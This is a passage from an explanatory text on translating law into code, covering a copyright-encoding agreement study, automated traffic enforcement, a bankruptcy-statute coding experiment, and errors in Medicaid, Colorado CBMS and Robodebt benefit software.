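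In the first week, each coder had up to seven and a half hours to encode four exceptions that let people use a copyrighted work without permission, for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They could not communicate with one another. In the second week, they encoded the sections that define what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it. They began with a two-hour online meeting, where they agreed on a list of terms, and then coded alone as before. In both weeks they worked from the text of the Act and left out case law.

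They wrote in Turnip, a language based on *defeasible deontic logic*. "Deontic" means the logic has symbols for obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exemptions. "Defeasible" means a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, which suits statutes full of exceptions. A Turnip coder first defines *atoms*, statements that can be true or false, such as "the purpose is research or study", and then combines them into if-then rules.

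To measure agreement, the researchers took two coders' files at a time and calculated:

similarity = atoms that both coders used / average number of atoms in the two files

They did the same for rules. Their software compared the text of the atoms and rules, so it could miss a match if two coders had named the same thing differently. The researchers therefore cleaned the files and measured again. They standardised capitalisation, removed words such as "the" and "a", put verbs in the present tense and repaired rules that would not run. The table shows the averages across the three pairs of coders.

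| | Week 1, no shared terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

In the first week, cleaning alone raised the similarity of the atoms from about 4% to 40%, so much of the apparent disagreement came from differences in spelling and naming.

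The effect of the meeting is harder to judge. It gave the coders a common vocabulary, and the researchers then measured how much vocabulary they shared, so a large rise was almost guaranteed. The figures for rules are more informative because the coders still wrote the rules alone. Even with agreed terms and cleaned files, most rules had no match. The closest pair in week two had written 43 rules each and scored 53.49%, which works out to 23 shared rules.

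Witt and colleagues used different sections in the two weeks so that the coders would not become too familiar with the text. Familiarity with the text therefore cannot explain the rise, but the second set of sections may have been easier to encode in the same way. The researchers accept that they cannot compare the weeks directly or generalise from three people.

The measure also gives low scores to pairs of coders who work at different levels of detail. In the first week, one coder used 47 atoms and another used 106. Even if all 47 had appeared in the longer file, the pair would have scored only 61%.

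### Notation and law

Some of the remaining differences had no legal significance. For example, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two rules that both lead to C, and the program will reach the same conclusions.

Other differences cause problems even though they look equally harmless. One section gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to rent out certain works reproduced in a sound recording, including literary works "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. Another wrote a general rule granting the right, an exception for computer programs, and a line that made the exception override the general rule. Witt and colleagues describe both versions as technically sound.

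The two versions can still give different answers when a fact is missing. In the logic Witt and colleagues describe, a rule applies only when all its conditions have been established. Suppose nobody has entered whether the work is a computer program. The single rule then does not apply, so the owner's right is not established. In the other version, the general rule does apply, so the owner has the right until someone establishes that the work is a computer program. A lawyer would recognise this as a question about the burden of proof, which the coders had answered differently by choosing different notations.

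Differences in how much detail programmers encode can also matter legally. For the research exception, one coder used a single atom for "research or study", while another separated research from study and both from several kinds of teaching. The researchers first considered this a matter of style and wrote a rule linking the detailed atoms to the general one. But an Australian court had considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study, so they concluded that the combined atom risked departing from the law.

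The clearest legal difference between the coders was in how they treated the word "shall". The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Two coders represented these as obligations. The third used plain statements, which didn't show that the decision-maker must consider the five matters.

Open terms produced fewer visible differences because the coders often did not try to resolve them. For example, the exception for criticism requires a "sufficient acknowledgement" of the work. Coders often marked atoms containing vague terms like this with an asterisk and a note that a person would have to interpret the term. This is sensible, but two identical encodings can then produce opposite results if two users interpret the term differently.

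### What agreement proves

The encodings of those five matters contain another problem, which Witt and colleagues do not mention. In the rules printed in the article, only one coder included the matter of how much of the work a person has copied and how substantial that part is. The other two left it out, although one of them labelled the rule as covering the whole list, from (a) to (e). Anyone who treated the majority view as correct would have removed the only complete version.

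Agreement between coders is weak evidence that they have read the law correctly, especially if they have similar training or work from the same summary. In Washington, the prison records office's release dates matched the software's for years because both were based on the department's misreading of *King*. AI models that code the same statute in the same way could also share a mistake.

Disagreement does not prove error either, as the two ways of writing "A or B" show. Witt and colleagues compared what the coders had written, so two programs that always gave the same answers could still score badly, whereas Shay and colleagues compared what the programs did. That is closer to what matters to a driver, but the total number of tickets can also hide differences. With a 10-mile tolerance, the invented drive results in one ticket, for the reading of 76. With a 5-mile tolerance and one ticket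 for each run, it also results in one, but for a longer offence.

Checking whether an encoding is *correct* requires an independent standard. Witt and colleagues use the meaning that Australian courts would give the statute. They have coders read the provision, consider it in the context of the whole Act and consult Parliament's purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, the coders turn to the courts' general presumptions about how statutes work. They then return to the text, write the code and test it, for instance against decided cases. In this experiment the researchers ran only preliminary tests.

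Even a full set of tests would leave gaps. A government cannot ask Australian courts in advance whether its code is right, because they hear a matter only when it involves an immediate right, duty or liability. Witt and colleagues also recommend that encoding teams combine legal and programming expertise, as teams of lawyers and programmers did when they worked on a bankruptcy statute.

### The case for leaving some discretion

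Some of the variation between the speeding programs was not a fault. Police officers also vary in whom they stop and what they overlook, and the students had to specify in advance what officers decide at the roadside. When the researchers asked the students after the experiment whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, according to Robohub. The other student would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself.

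Hartzog and colleagues argue that the cost and unpredictability of human enforcement are worth keeping. They think legislatures probably wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would take effort and that officers would use it where it was justified. A fine that seems reasonable for an occasional ticket becomes absurd when a machine catches every violation. At a hypothetical $100 a ticket, the driver of the Prius would owe more than $50,000 for one commute. If lawmakers did count on patchy enforcement, a program that punishes every violation follows their text but not their intended meaning, although Hartzog and colleagues do not show what any particular legislature assumed.

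They also point to cases that a sensor cannot judge. A driver may be taking someone to hospital, and many crimes allow a defence of necessity for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. The data can also be wrong, as when a repair crew leaves behind an electronic sign setting a 15 mph limit on a freeway. Most broadly, they argue that societies need some room for disobedience, because people have changed unjust laws partly by breaking them. That argument is stronger for political protest than for speeding.

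They propose dividing enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that whoever automates one of these should preserve some inefficiency and human judgment elsewhere in the process. In Modesto, California, for instance, a police officer checked each violation that the city's red-light cameras reported, usually about 40 cars a day, and rejected around a fifth of them. Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that required an officer or parking attendant to witness the violation and issue the ticket in person.

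Human review of this kind has limits. Hartzog and colleagues cite research on *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer even when they suspect it is malfunctioning. The officer in Modesto apparently avoided this bias, but needed a few hours to check 40 cars. Nobody could give the same attention to hundreds of alerts from every commuter. Someone would first have to program the software to group readings and ignore small excesses, so human review cannot replace those choices.

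### The case for treating drivers alike

Discretion also lets officers be lenient with some people and not others. In Florida, the cost of a speeding ticket jumps at 10 miles per hour over the limit, and officers often write down 9 to spare the driver the higher fine. According to Mother Jones' *New Study Says Florida Traffic Cops Are Biased* (2017), 35% of white drivers got this break, compared with 25% of Black and Hispanic drivers.

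A later study used detailed location data to test whether differences in driving could explain the pattern. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) reports that the researchers found no discernible difference in speeding, yet police were 33% more likely to ticket minority drivers for speeding and fined them 34% more.

Hartzog and colleagues concede that preserving discretion will often preserve this problem. They cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who argued that widespread automated enforcement would also end many traffic stops that officers use as a pretext to look for evidence of other crimes. Safety is another argument for automated enforcement. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* cites evidence that active and automated enforcement, along with measures such as speed humps, can significantly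 reduce speeds, crashes and injuries.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the leniency that drivers rely on does not depend on their circumstances. A margin of 5 miles per hour is a rule, even if no statute contains it, and software can apply it to everyone equally. Red-light cameras often already allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The Florida figures are a reason to put such margins in code and publish them. Shay and colleagues called for open code and for a body to set standards for automated enforcement.

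A fixed margin does not help the driver on the way to hospital, who needs a person with the power to cancel the ticket. At the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the experiment, an audience member brought up YouTube's software for detecting copyright violations, which sometimes removes lawful videos. Harry Surden, who moderated the session, concluded that an automated decision should be as easy to appeal as it was to impose.

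## Lawyers and programmers coding a bankruptcy statute together

Witt and colleagues advised teams that encode legislation to combine legal and programming expertise, and other scholars often suggest the same fix for faulty legal software. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested that advice by asking teams with and without a law student to turn the same part of a US bankruptcy statute into a program.

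The University of Michigan researchers recruited 19 programmers and six law students in 2021 and formed 15 teams. Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. The programmers had industry experience but no graduate courses in law. The law students, in their second or third year, had worked in legal jobs but had not studied computer science at college.

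Each team got a laptop with a skeleton website that had a start page, a question page and a result page. As a warm-up, they wrote a program that advises people whether to wear a coat. Then they had to write one that asks members of the public about their circumstances and predicts whether an excerpt from the statute applies to them. They could search the internet and had up to five hours for everything. The researchers recorded the screens and conversations and saved a copy of the code every thirty seconds, so they could often trace a mistake in a finished program to the remark or note behind it, which the investigators in Washington could not do for *King*.

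### Three kinds of debt and one open standard

A bankruptcy court can cancel, or *discharge*, a person's debts. Section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code lists the debts that are not discharged, and the excerpt contained three of them. Paragraph (4) covers debts for embezzlement, theft, and fraud by someone in a position of trust. Paragraph (5) covers domestic support, such as child support or alimony. Paragraph (8) covers money that the debtor received for education and has to repay, unless excluding the debt from discharge "would impose an undue hardship on the debtor and the debtor's dependents". The full section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, names student loans in neighbouring items that the excerpt left out. The researchers treated the excerpt as covering student loans, and the same hardship exception applies to them.

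Under settled law, courts check separately whether each debt is one of the kinds on the list. If someone owes medical bills, child support and a student loan, the court can cancel the medical bills but not the child support, and it can cancel the student loan only if repaying it would cause hardship.

"Undue hardship", by contrast, is a standard, and courts have developed two tests for it. Under the *Brunner* test, named after a 1987 case, debtors must prove that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this will probably last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Federal courts in two regional circuits instead weigh the "totality of circumstances", meaning the debtor's past, present and likely future resources, reasonable living expenses and anything else relevant. Reyes Bordeaux, Branson and colleagues (2026),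 in *Student Loans in 2026*, point out that when the *Brunner* court wrote its test, borrowers could have loans more than five years old cancelled without showing hardship. Congress ended that option in 1998, so the same test now applies to old loans too.

### Two correct tools out of fifteen

To check how the teams had coded the structure, the researchers tested each finished program on invented debtors who owed more than one kind of debt. A correct program had to give advice on every kind of debt the debtor owed. Only two of the 15 did, one from a mixed team and one from a pair of programmers.

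Several teams of programmers came to believe that people could escape a fraud debt by becoming students. The word "unless" probably led them there. In the excerpt, paragraph (8) comes after the paragraphs on fraud and domestic support and begins "unless excepting such debt from discharge". Someone who reads the three paragraphs as one continuous sentence may take "such debt" to mean the fraud debt mentioned earlier, and "unless" to introduce an exception to everything above it. Student debt then looks like a way out of paragraph (4), when it is really the only kind of debt that the exception covers. The correct rule for fraud is:

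a fraud debt survives

The misread rule is:

a fraud debt survives, unless the debtor also has student debt

Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy at all. Their programs stopped as soon as the user mentioned child support and did not prompt for other debts. Some programs from mixed teams likewise stopped when the user mentioned fraud. The table shows how each kind of mistake would affect a debtor who owes money for embezzlement and has a student loan that would cause undue hardship.

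| Program | Embezzlement debt | Student loan |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | survives | court can cancel it |
| Treats student debt as a way out of fraud | court can cancel it | court can cancel it |
| Stops at the first debt that survives | survives | no advice |

One programmer asked their partner whether a fraudster would then only have to take out a student loan. The partner replied that this "doesn't seem right" but seemed to be what the statute said. They trusted their reading even though they had noticed that it defeated any sensible purpose. Escher and colleagues call the programmers' approach textualist because it relied on the words alone. But a legal textualist would have avoided this mistake, because the exception applies only to debts "under this paragraph".

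The materials may have made the task harder than necessary. In the full statute, an "or" near the end of the list shows that its items are alternatives, but the excerpt omitted that part. The instructions also asked for a program that predicts whether "this section" applies to the user. A program that finds a fraud debt, reports that the section applies and stops has arguably answered that question. The researchers wanted advice on each debt, so some of the failures may have occurred because their instruction didn't say what they meant. That mismatch cannot explain the loophole for fraudsters or the ban on bankruptcy for parents who pay child support.

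The researchers also called a program "correct" based only on whether it considered the three kinds of debt separately. Under another part of section 523 in the U.S. Code, the court cancels most debts of the kind in paragraph (4) unless the creditor asks it to rule on the debt and wins. A program that tells every embezzler that the debt will survive is therefore too strict, even if it considers the three kinds separately.

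### Whether the law students helped

One of the six mixed teams got the structure right, compared with one of the nine teams without a law student. Having a lawyer on the team therefore doesn't guarantee the right structure, but these numbers are too small to show whether it helps. The usual 95% confidence interval for one success in six runs from under 1% to about 64%, so mixed teams in general could do far better than programmers alone or no better at all.

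In the recordings, the law students spent a median of 31 minutes on legal research and the programmers spent seven. Most of the law students used professional databases, and they checked that later courts had not overruled the cases they found. The programmers mostly used Google and did not discuss whether a site was reliable. One programmer searched for "dependents" and found the definition from tax law, without realising that bankruptcy law has its own.

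When the law students talked about the statute directly, they did not give their partners wrong information. Most of the pairs' programs were still wrong, so the meaning must have been lost between what the law student knew and what the programmer typed.

### Flowcharts and outlines

In all six mixed teams, the law student interpreted the statute and the programmer wrote the code. When one programmer asked for an opinion, the law student replied, "I'm doing no code." But the law students still had to explain their interpretations to the programmers, and spoken instructions often failed because the programmers repeated them back incorrectly.

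Five of the six teams therefore wrote an *intermediate representation*, a document between the legal text and the code. Most of these were outlines that listed the questions and what should happen after each answer. One law student drew a flowchart, and others tried formal logic or pseudocode, a program written in semi-ordinary language.

These documents prevented some misquotations but left out information the program needed. An outline might include the advice for a "yes" answer but not whether the program should then stop or go on to the next question. A human reader might not notice the omission, but the program has to do one or the other. In several teams, the law student never wrote down what should happen to someone with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer had to guess.

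The flowchart had a different problem, because it was clear but wrong. The law student who drew it had first explained aloud that if the user answered "yes" to question one, the section applied "and we're done". The programmer took this to mean that the program should go on to question two. The law student corrected the programmer and then shared the flowchart, on which the path for someone with a fraud debt ended without any questions about child support or student loans. The programmer's first interpretation was closer to the law, but the flowchart replaced it with the law student's mistaken one.

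Escher and colleagues could not tell whether this law student had misunderstood the statute or had only struggled to draw it. Other law students explained the statute's structure correctly aloud but still produced incomplete designs, which suggests that they had trouble translating it into a design. Legal training does not teach people to list every combination of facts in advance. The programmer then changed the design further while coding the flowchart, removing some messages and connections and adding others.

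Programmers nevertheless tended to treat the documents as final, and sometimes kept to the written version when a law student asked aloud for a change. One law student noticed that the program jumped to the wrong question after the one about education debts. The programmer replied that they did not know the logic, so any problem must lie in the written questions. The law student could not say how to change the outline, and the team left the mistake in.

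Testing might have caught these mistakes, but in half of the mixed teams the law student, who could have recognised a wrong answer, took no part in it. These students seem to have regarded testing as technical work, since the programmers did it while fixing bugs. In the team with the flowchart, a test revealed an error. The programmer ran the program again with slightly different answers, did not see the error and declared that the program worked "completely fine". The law student accepted this.

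French agencies hand work over in much the same way. According to *Catala* (2021), a paper about a programming language for statutes, their lawyers write a specification and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute again. The flowchart for the bankruptcy excerpt failed even though the excerpt needed only a handful of questions, and flowcharts become less useful as programs grow. Suffolk LIT Lab's *Representing Law as Code* warns developers of legal software that a flowchart with hundreds of paths is often harder to read than the code.

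### The mixed team that succeeded

Early on, the law student on the successful mixed team told the programmer in a chat message that someone with domestic support "cannot use Ch 11", one of the forms of bankruptcy. This was presumably shorthand for the support debt surviving. Taken literally, it would have excluded everyone who owed child support, the same mistake that some of the programmer-only teams made.

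The programmer planned twelve different responses, probably one for each possible case: a fraud debt or none, a support debt or none, and either no student debt, student debt with undue hardship, or student debt without it (2 × 2 × 3 = 12). The law student suggested a simpler design with "less typing". The programmer explained that a program can assemble the responses from parts, so nobody has to write out all twelve.

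The law student and the programmer kept returning to the law while they worked. The law student read aloud from court decisions, including one in which judges refused to cancel the student loans of an unemployed person with diabetic nerve damage because they thought the debtor could do a desk job. The programmer asked questions, and the answers changed the design. The law student also asked what each file of code did. By the end they were discussing programming problems in programming terms, and the law student's last set of instructions was pseudocode with "if" and "else if" branches. The finished program produced a piece of advice for each kind of debt and joined the pieces.

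Pseudocode can still contain the structural mistake. A chain of "else if" branches stops at the first one that applies, so a careless version would have ignored a student loan whenever the user also had a fraud debt. But an author who knows how the branches work can see where the program will stop. Many of the outlines did not show this.

Extra time does not explain this team's success, since it spent 2 hours 37 minutes on the main task, slightly less than the average for mixed teams. Another team spent an hour longer, and its law student spent over 20 minutes explaining the statute, including both hardship tests, with examples, yet its program had the wrong structure. This was the law student who refused to have anything to do with the code, and who also stayed out of debugging. The comparison covers only two teams, but it suggests that the lawyer's understanding of the program and the programmer's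 understanding of the law both matter.

The successful pair of programmers, who had no lawyer, disagreed about how the paragraphs were related. One thought that they depended on one another. The other looked up the section, found an explanation by the National Consumer Law Center, and persuaded the first that each kind of debt was separate. Pairs who divided the research had no such arguments, because each partner accepted whatever the other reported.

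### A harsher test of hardship

The mixed teams differed much more clearly from the others in how they treated "undue hardship". All six law students recognised that the phrase was open to interpretation, but no programmer-only team did.

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Programmers only (9 teams) | Mixed (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so all student debt survives | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user interpret it | 6 | 0 |
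| Took a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Used a strict version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Three of the programmer-only teams found descriptions of the *Brunner* test but did not use it, apparently because they thought that adding anything to its wording would distort the statute. Their programs asked users whether repayment would cause undue hardship. That keeps the text intact but asks people without a lawyer to answer the legal question that brought them to the site. The two teams that borrowed from disability law copied a definition about burdens on employers.

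Five law students used the courts' tests but tightened them because they thought a computer needed sharp categories. Three of the mixed teams used only *Brunner*, which one law student preferred because it was "much more specific". Two other teams combined the two tests in a way no court has. Many of the law students also replaced *Brunner*'s "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line. One program asked, "Would you be unable to afford food, water, or minimal basic necessities?" Judges have been more generous. One court allowed debtors a small source of recreation, even if only watching television or keeping a pet.

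The choice of *Brunner* alone may have mattered less than the rewording. An appeals court that uses the totality test has called it "less restrictive" but has also said the difference "may not be that significant". Using the poverty line, however, makes a large difference. The 2026 poverty line for a single person is $15,960, according to the Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research's *2026 HHS Poverty Guidelines* (2026). Suppose a single debtor earns $26,000 a year and has $27,000 of necessary living expenses. A program that uses the poverty line will find no hardship, because the debtor earns about $10,000 too much, even though the debtor has no money left to repay the loan.

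Government lawyers would now treat this debtor differently. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Department Attorneys Regarding Student Loan Bankruptcy Litigation* (2022) instructs them to compare the debtor's income with the expenses that the tax authority's published standards allow. If those expenses exceed the income, the debtor meets the first of the guidance's three conditions. The lawyers should also consider good reasons for spending more than the standard amount, such as a special diet, and count needs that the debtor is going without, such as childcare.

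The guidance appeared after the experiment, so the law students could not have used it, and it does not bind the courts. But it shows that people can make a standard more definite without making it harsher. For instance, the department's lawyers are to presume that an inability to pay will last if the debtor is 65 or older, but younger debtors can still use other evidence to prove that theirs will last. Reyes Bordeaux and colleagues report that about 85% of borrowers who used this process got a recommendation to cancel some or all of their student debt. However, unlike the law students, the department was trying to increase that number.

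Escher and colleagues ask whether turning standards into code generally makes them harsher, and call for research on other areas of law. Hart's distinction between a word's settled core and its doubtful cases offers one explanation. People below the poverty line are in the core of "hardship". If coders keep only the clear cases and the program returns "no" for everyone else, every doubtful case goes against the person asking. Five mixed teams tightened the test, including the one with the correct structure. The sixth avoided this by sending anyone with student debt to a lawyer, which is safer but gives little help to people who cannot afford one.

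### Confidence in the finished programs

After finishing, 16 of the 19 programmers (84%) and four of the six law students (67%) said they would put their program on a website that gives legal advice to the public. Fifteen programmers (79%) but none of the law students said they would let a busy court use the program to decide cases, with clerks who had no legal training recording its output as the official result.

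Only three programmers had worked on a program with the correct structure, and one of them refused to let a court use it. So at least 13 of the 15 programmers who agreed to court use had worked on a program that gave wrong or incomplete answers. The law students were more cautious about court use, but at least three of them would have published a faulty program as advice.

Programmers who admitted that their work might contain mistakes usually meant bugs, which they expected testing to find. The two exceptions were the programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partners, and both refused to let their programs decide cases. One of them wrote, "While my software works, I am unsure about my understanding of the law," and that programmer's code did have the wrong structure. Cautious programmers may ask more questions to begin with, so the discussions may not have caused their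 caution.

Escher and colleagues attribute much of this to training. Programmers learn to reason within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers learn to consider how courts and other institutions apply a text. Burdon (2024) likewise distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpreting legislation for coding.

### Whether clear law is easy to code

Thirteen of the 15 teams failed on the part of the statute with a settled structure. This is evidence against the common assumption that a determinate law is straightforward to translate into code. Escher and colleagues present it as a challenge to Surden's thesis, but Surden did not treat determinacy as sufficient for automation. A provision that leaves judges no choice can still confuse a newcomer, especially one who reads only three paragraphs from a list of more than twenty.

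Escher and colleagues go further and conclude that nobody can know in advance whether a given law will translate accurately. Their evidence comes from students who worked for less than five hours on one American provision, without a project manager or a required testing method. The researchers say these conditions resemble a weekend hackathon or a small nonprofit more than a company like the maker of TurboTax, which has had decades to correct its software. They also caution that the findings may apply less well in countries where past court decisions matter less.

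Determinacy still helped in practice in this experiment, because the researchers knew the right answer for each combination of debts and could find the mistakes by comparing it with the program's output. A law student who had tried the same twelve combinations before the team finished would probably have found the same mistakes in a few minutes. Nobody could write a similar list of right answers for undue hardship, since two judges may disagree about the same debtor.

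## Benefit systems that applied rules the law did not contain

Many of the bankruptcy programs gave one answer per debtor when the law required one per debt. In 2023, more than half of the American states discovered a similar mistake in the software that renews health coverage for people on low incomes. The software made one decision per household, although federal rules required one per person, and hundreds of thousands of people lost coverage they still qualified for.

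The cover came from Medicaid, which the federal government and the states run together, and from the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), for children whose families earn slightly too much for Medicaid. States normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. They must first try to renew cover using records they already hold, such as wage data, which is known as an *ex parte* renewal. They may send a form only to people whose eligibility the records do not settle. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep everyone enrolled, and states began removing people again in April 2023.

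### A parent and child with different limits

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, quoted the regulation in a letter to the states dated 30 August 2023, *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level*: "the agency must make a redetermination of eligibility without requiring information from the individual" if it can do so from reliable information "contained in the individual's account" or from newer information it holds.

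In an attachment, CMS gives the example of Maria, 35, and her child John, 4. Their income is 200% of the federal poverty level, and their state's Medicaid limit is 133% for adults and 210% for children. John qualifies on the records alone, so the state must renew his coverage. Maria's income looks too high, so the state must send her a form. If she does not return it, she loses coverage and John keeps his.

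The US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, first spotted the household error while helping states with their systems. Its *Individual/household determinations* lists several forms the error took in software. The table shows three of them applied to John.

| How the program works | John's automatic check | John's cover if Maria returns no form |
|---|---|---|
| Checks each person against that person's own limit | passes, because 200 is below 210 | continues |
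| Applies the lowest limit in the household to everyone | fails, because 200 is above 133 | ends |
| Stops the whole case when one person has a problem | has no effect | ends |
| Filters out complicated households before checking anyone | never runs | ends |

In the last row, the state may have coded both income limits correctly. Testing only the limits would reveal nothing wrong, because the program never reaches them.

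The mistake is easy to make because much of the process concerns the household, even though the state decides eligibility for each person individually. Maria and John share an income and a renewal form, and the state may send them a single notice. Information about one can also change the result for the other. If the form Maria returns shows an income of 230%, John moves from Medicaid to CHIP, whose limit in this example is 250%.

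The regulation's text and purpose both support checking each person separately. The text refers to the individual, and higher limits for children would achieve little if a child who met them could lose coverage because of a parent's missing paperwork. But according to GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, Illinois officials had not read federal guidance as requiring a separate check for each person. Officials in some other states wrongly believed that their software complied. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, said the issue had not emerged before. An example like Maria's would have helped most before the states wrote their software.

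### How many people lost cover

CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) gave the first official count, which was 30 states and nearly 500,000 people. Nevada and Pennsylvania each reported more than 100,000 people, according to Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). CMS later revised the totals to 29 states and about 420,000 people. One of the 29 states corrected its software before anyone lost coverage.

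GAO reports that states removed about 27 million people during the whole review, so the household error accounts for roughly 1.6% of them. By January 2024 the states had reinstated everyone they had identified as affected by the error. CMS told them to restore coverage back to the date it ended, which helps with unpaid bills but not with doctor's visits that families put off.

Repairing the software took longer. In April 2024 some states were still renewing the affected people by hand. As a stopgap, USDS suggested that a state run the month's renewals on a copy of its system, list the people the program would wrongly remove, and renew them in the real system before the official run. Under CMS's *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* (2024), states have until the end of 2026 to meet all existing renewal rules.

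A 2025 law makes the difference between a person and a household matter even more. From January 2027, most adults who qualify through the Medicaid expansion must renew every six months, while children will still renew every twelve. CMS's *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations,” Section 71107 of the “Working Families Tax Cut”* (2026) warns states not to break these rules by shortening or extending one person's period to match the rest of the family. Software that stores a single renewal date for each household will therefore be wrong for many families. Mistakes could also take effect quickly, because 44 states' systems automatically close a case around the renewal date if no renewal information has arrived, according to *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026).

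The new law is also ambiguous. It applies to renewals "scheduled on or after" 1 January 2027, and CMS concluded that "scheduled" could refer either to the date a renewal begins or to the act of setting that date. If someone's twelve-month period started on 1 November 2026, it is shortened to end on 30 April 2027 under the first reading, but its end date of 31 October 2027 is unchanged under the second. CMS lets each state choose, so two states' programs can produce end dates six months apart and both be correct. This time, officials noticed the two readings and published them before programmers had to guess.

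### Colorado's incorrect rules

Many states shared the household error, which was a single misreading, but Colorado's benefits software contained hundreds of different ones. In September 2004 the state introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which worked out eligibility and payments for Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron used the notes accompanying software updates to show that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007.

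Some of these rules added conditions. CBMS refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised, and to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Others left out expenses that the law let households count when applying for food stamps, such as telephone bills. A few favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave college students food stamps even if they did not work the required twenty hours a week. One rule, which resembled the later household error, excluded a child's relatives from Medicaid because the child already had it.

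Citron estimates that the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Newspapers reported the cancer rule in 2005, but it was not corrected until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right results, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The workarounds helped claimants at the time but made the records an unreliable account of what the program had done.

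According to a 2004 newspaper report that Citron cites, when a caseworker recorded that someone was homeless, the program required the caseworker to enter whether that person was a "beggar". Neither federal nor state policy called for this.

Citron builds a hypothetical case around the question about begging. A 60-year-old woman who gets food stamps loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law can treat people as homeless while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, for up to 90 days, and homelessness can increase the payment. CBMS nevertheless classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, the code may wrongly exclude anyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging may have counted against her. Nobody can tell which from the result. Citron does not show that the "beggar"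 answer changed any real person's payment, but even if it had no effect on payments, the question could humiliate people into giving up their claims.

### How a rule gets into a program

Citron points to several ways a program can acquire rules that no legislature or agency adopted. A programmer may simplify a complicated provision or misread it. A program can also make permanent the informal habits that caseworkers develop when official policy is unclear. Citron does not trace how the "beggar" question got into CBMS.

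A benefit system can apply a rule that nobody wrote. In 2005 Florida required people to apply for public assistance online and to choose their status from a menu. State law allowed relatives who were raising a child to claim on the child's behalf, but the menu had no option for them. Because there was no other way to apply, the missing option in effect made these relatives ineligible, and caseworkers could not override it. The state later settled a legal challenge and agreed to correct the form.

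Citron attributes Colorado's errors to programmers who mistranslated policy. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), by Citron and Ryan Calo, likewise attributes such errors mostly to mistake or inattention. The evidence about who made the mistakes is weaker than the evidence that the code was wrong. If a policy office had given a programmer an incorrect instruction, the later correction to the software would have looked much the same.

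### Rules that nobody announced

A US federal agency making a new rule must usually publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final decision. States have similar procedures. People in Colorado could comment on the official benefit rules, but not on the different rules in CBMS. The state had not published the code, which was proprietary because an outside company had built the system.

Citron argues that the altered rules were legally new rules, whether or not anyone meant to make them. Courts decide whether an agency has made a rule by looking at what it does. A federal appeals court once found that an agency had in effect adopted a rule because it had followed a policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. CBMS applied its mistaken rules in hundreds of thousands of cases.

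"Interpretative" rules, which only clarify existing law, are often exempt from public comment. An agency might say that its code only clarifies the law, but Citron replies that outsiders cannot judge this claim without seeing the code. That seems right, and it is hard to see how an income limit that appears in no statute could count as clarification.

But the comment procedure could not have solved the problem on its own, because an agency cannot publish a rule it does not know it has made. Somebody first has to compare the program with the law. Colorado tried CBMS in a few counties for 20 days before introducing it statewide, and the contractor did not test whether the coded rules matched official policy.

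### Income averaging in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits, applied a rule to the wrong period of time. By law, the amount of most working-age benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. The scheme's software spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the period of employment, which was often recorded as the whole year, and treated the average as what the person had earned every fortnight.

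Suppose, as a simplified example, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker stays on one employer's books all year but gets no shifts for the first 13 fortnights, and correctly claims the full benefit. The worker then earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The year's earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 a fortnight.

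Correct benefit: 13 × $500 = $6,500

Benefit with averaged earnings: 13 × ($500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100)) = 13 × $50 = $650

Alleged debt: $6,500 − $650 = $5,850

The worker owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of $5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also give the right total for someone who claims all year with varying earnings, if those earnings always stay in the range where each extra dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. It fails for people who move in and out of work, as many who need unemployment benefits do.

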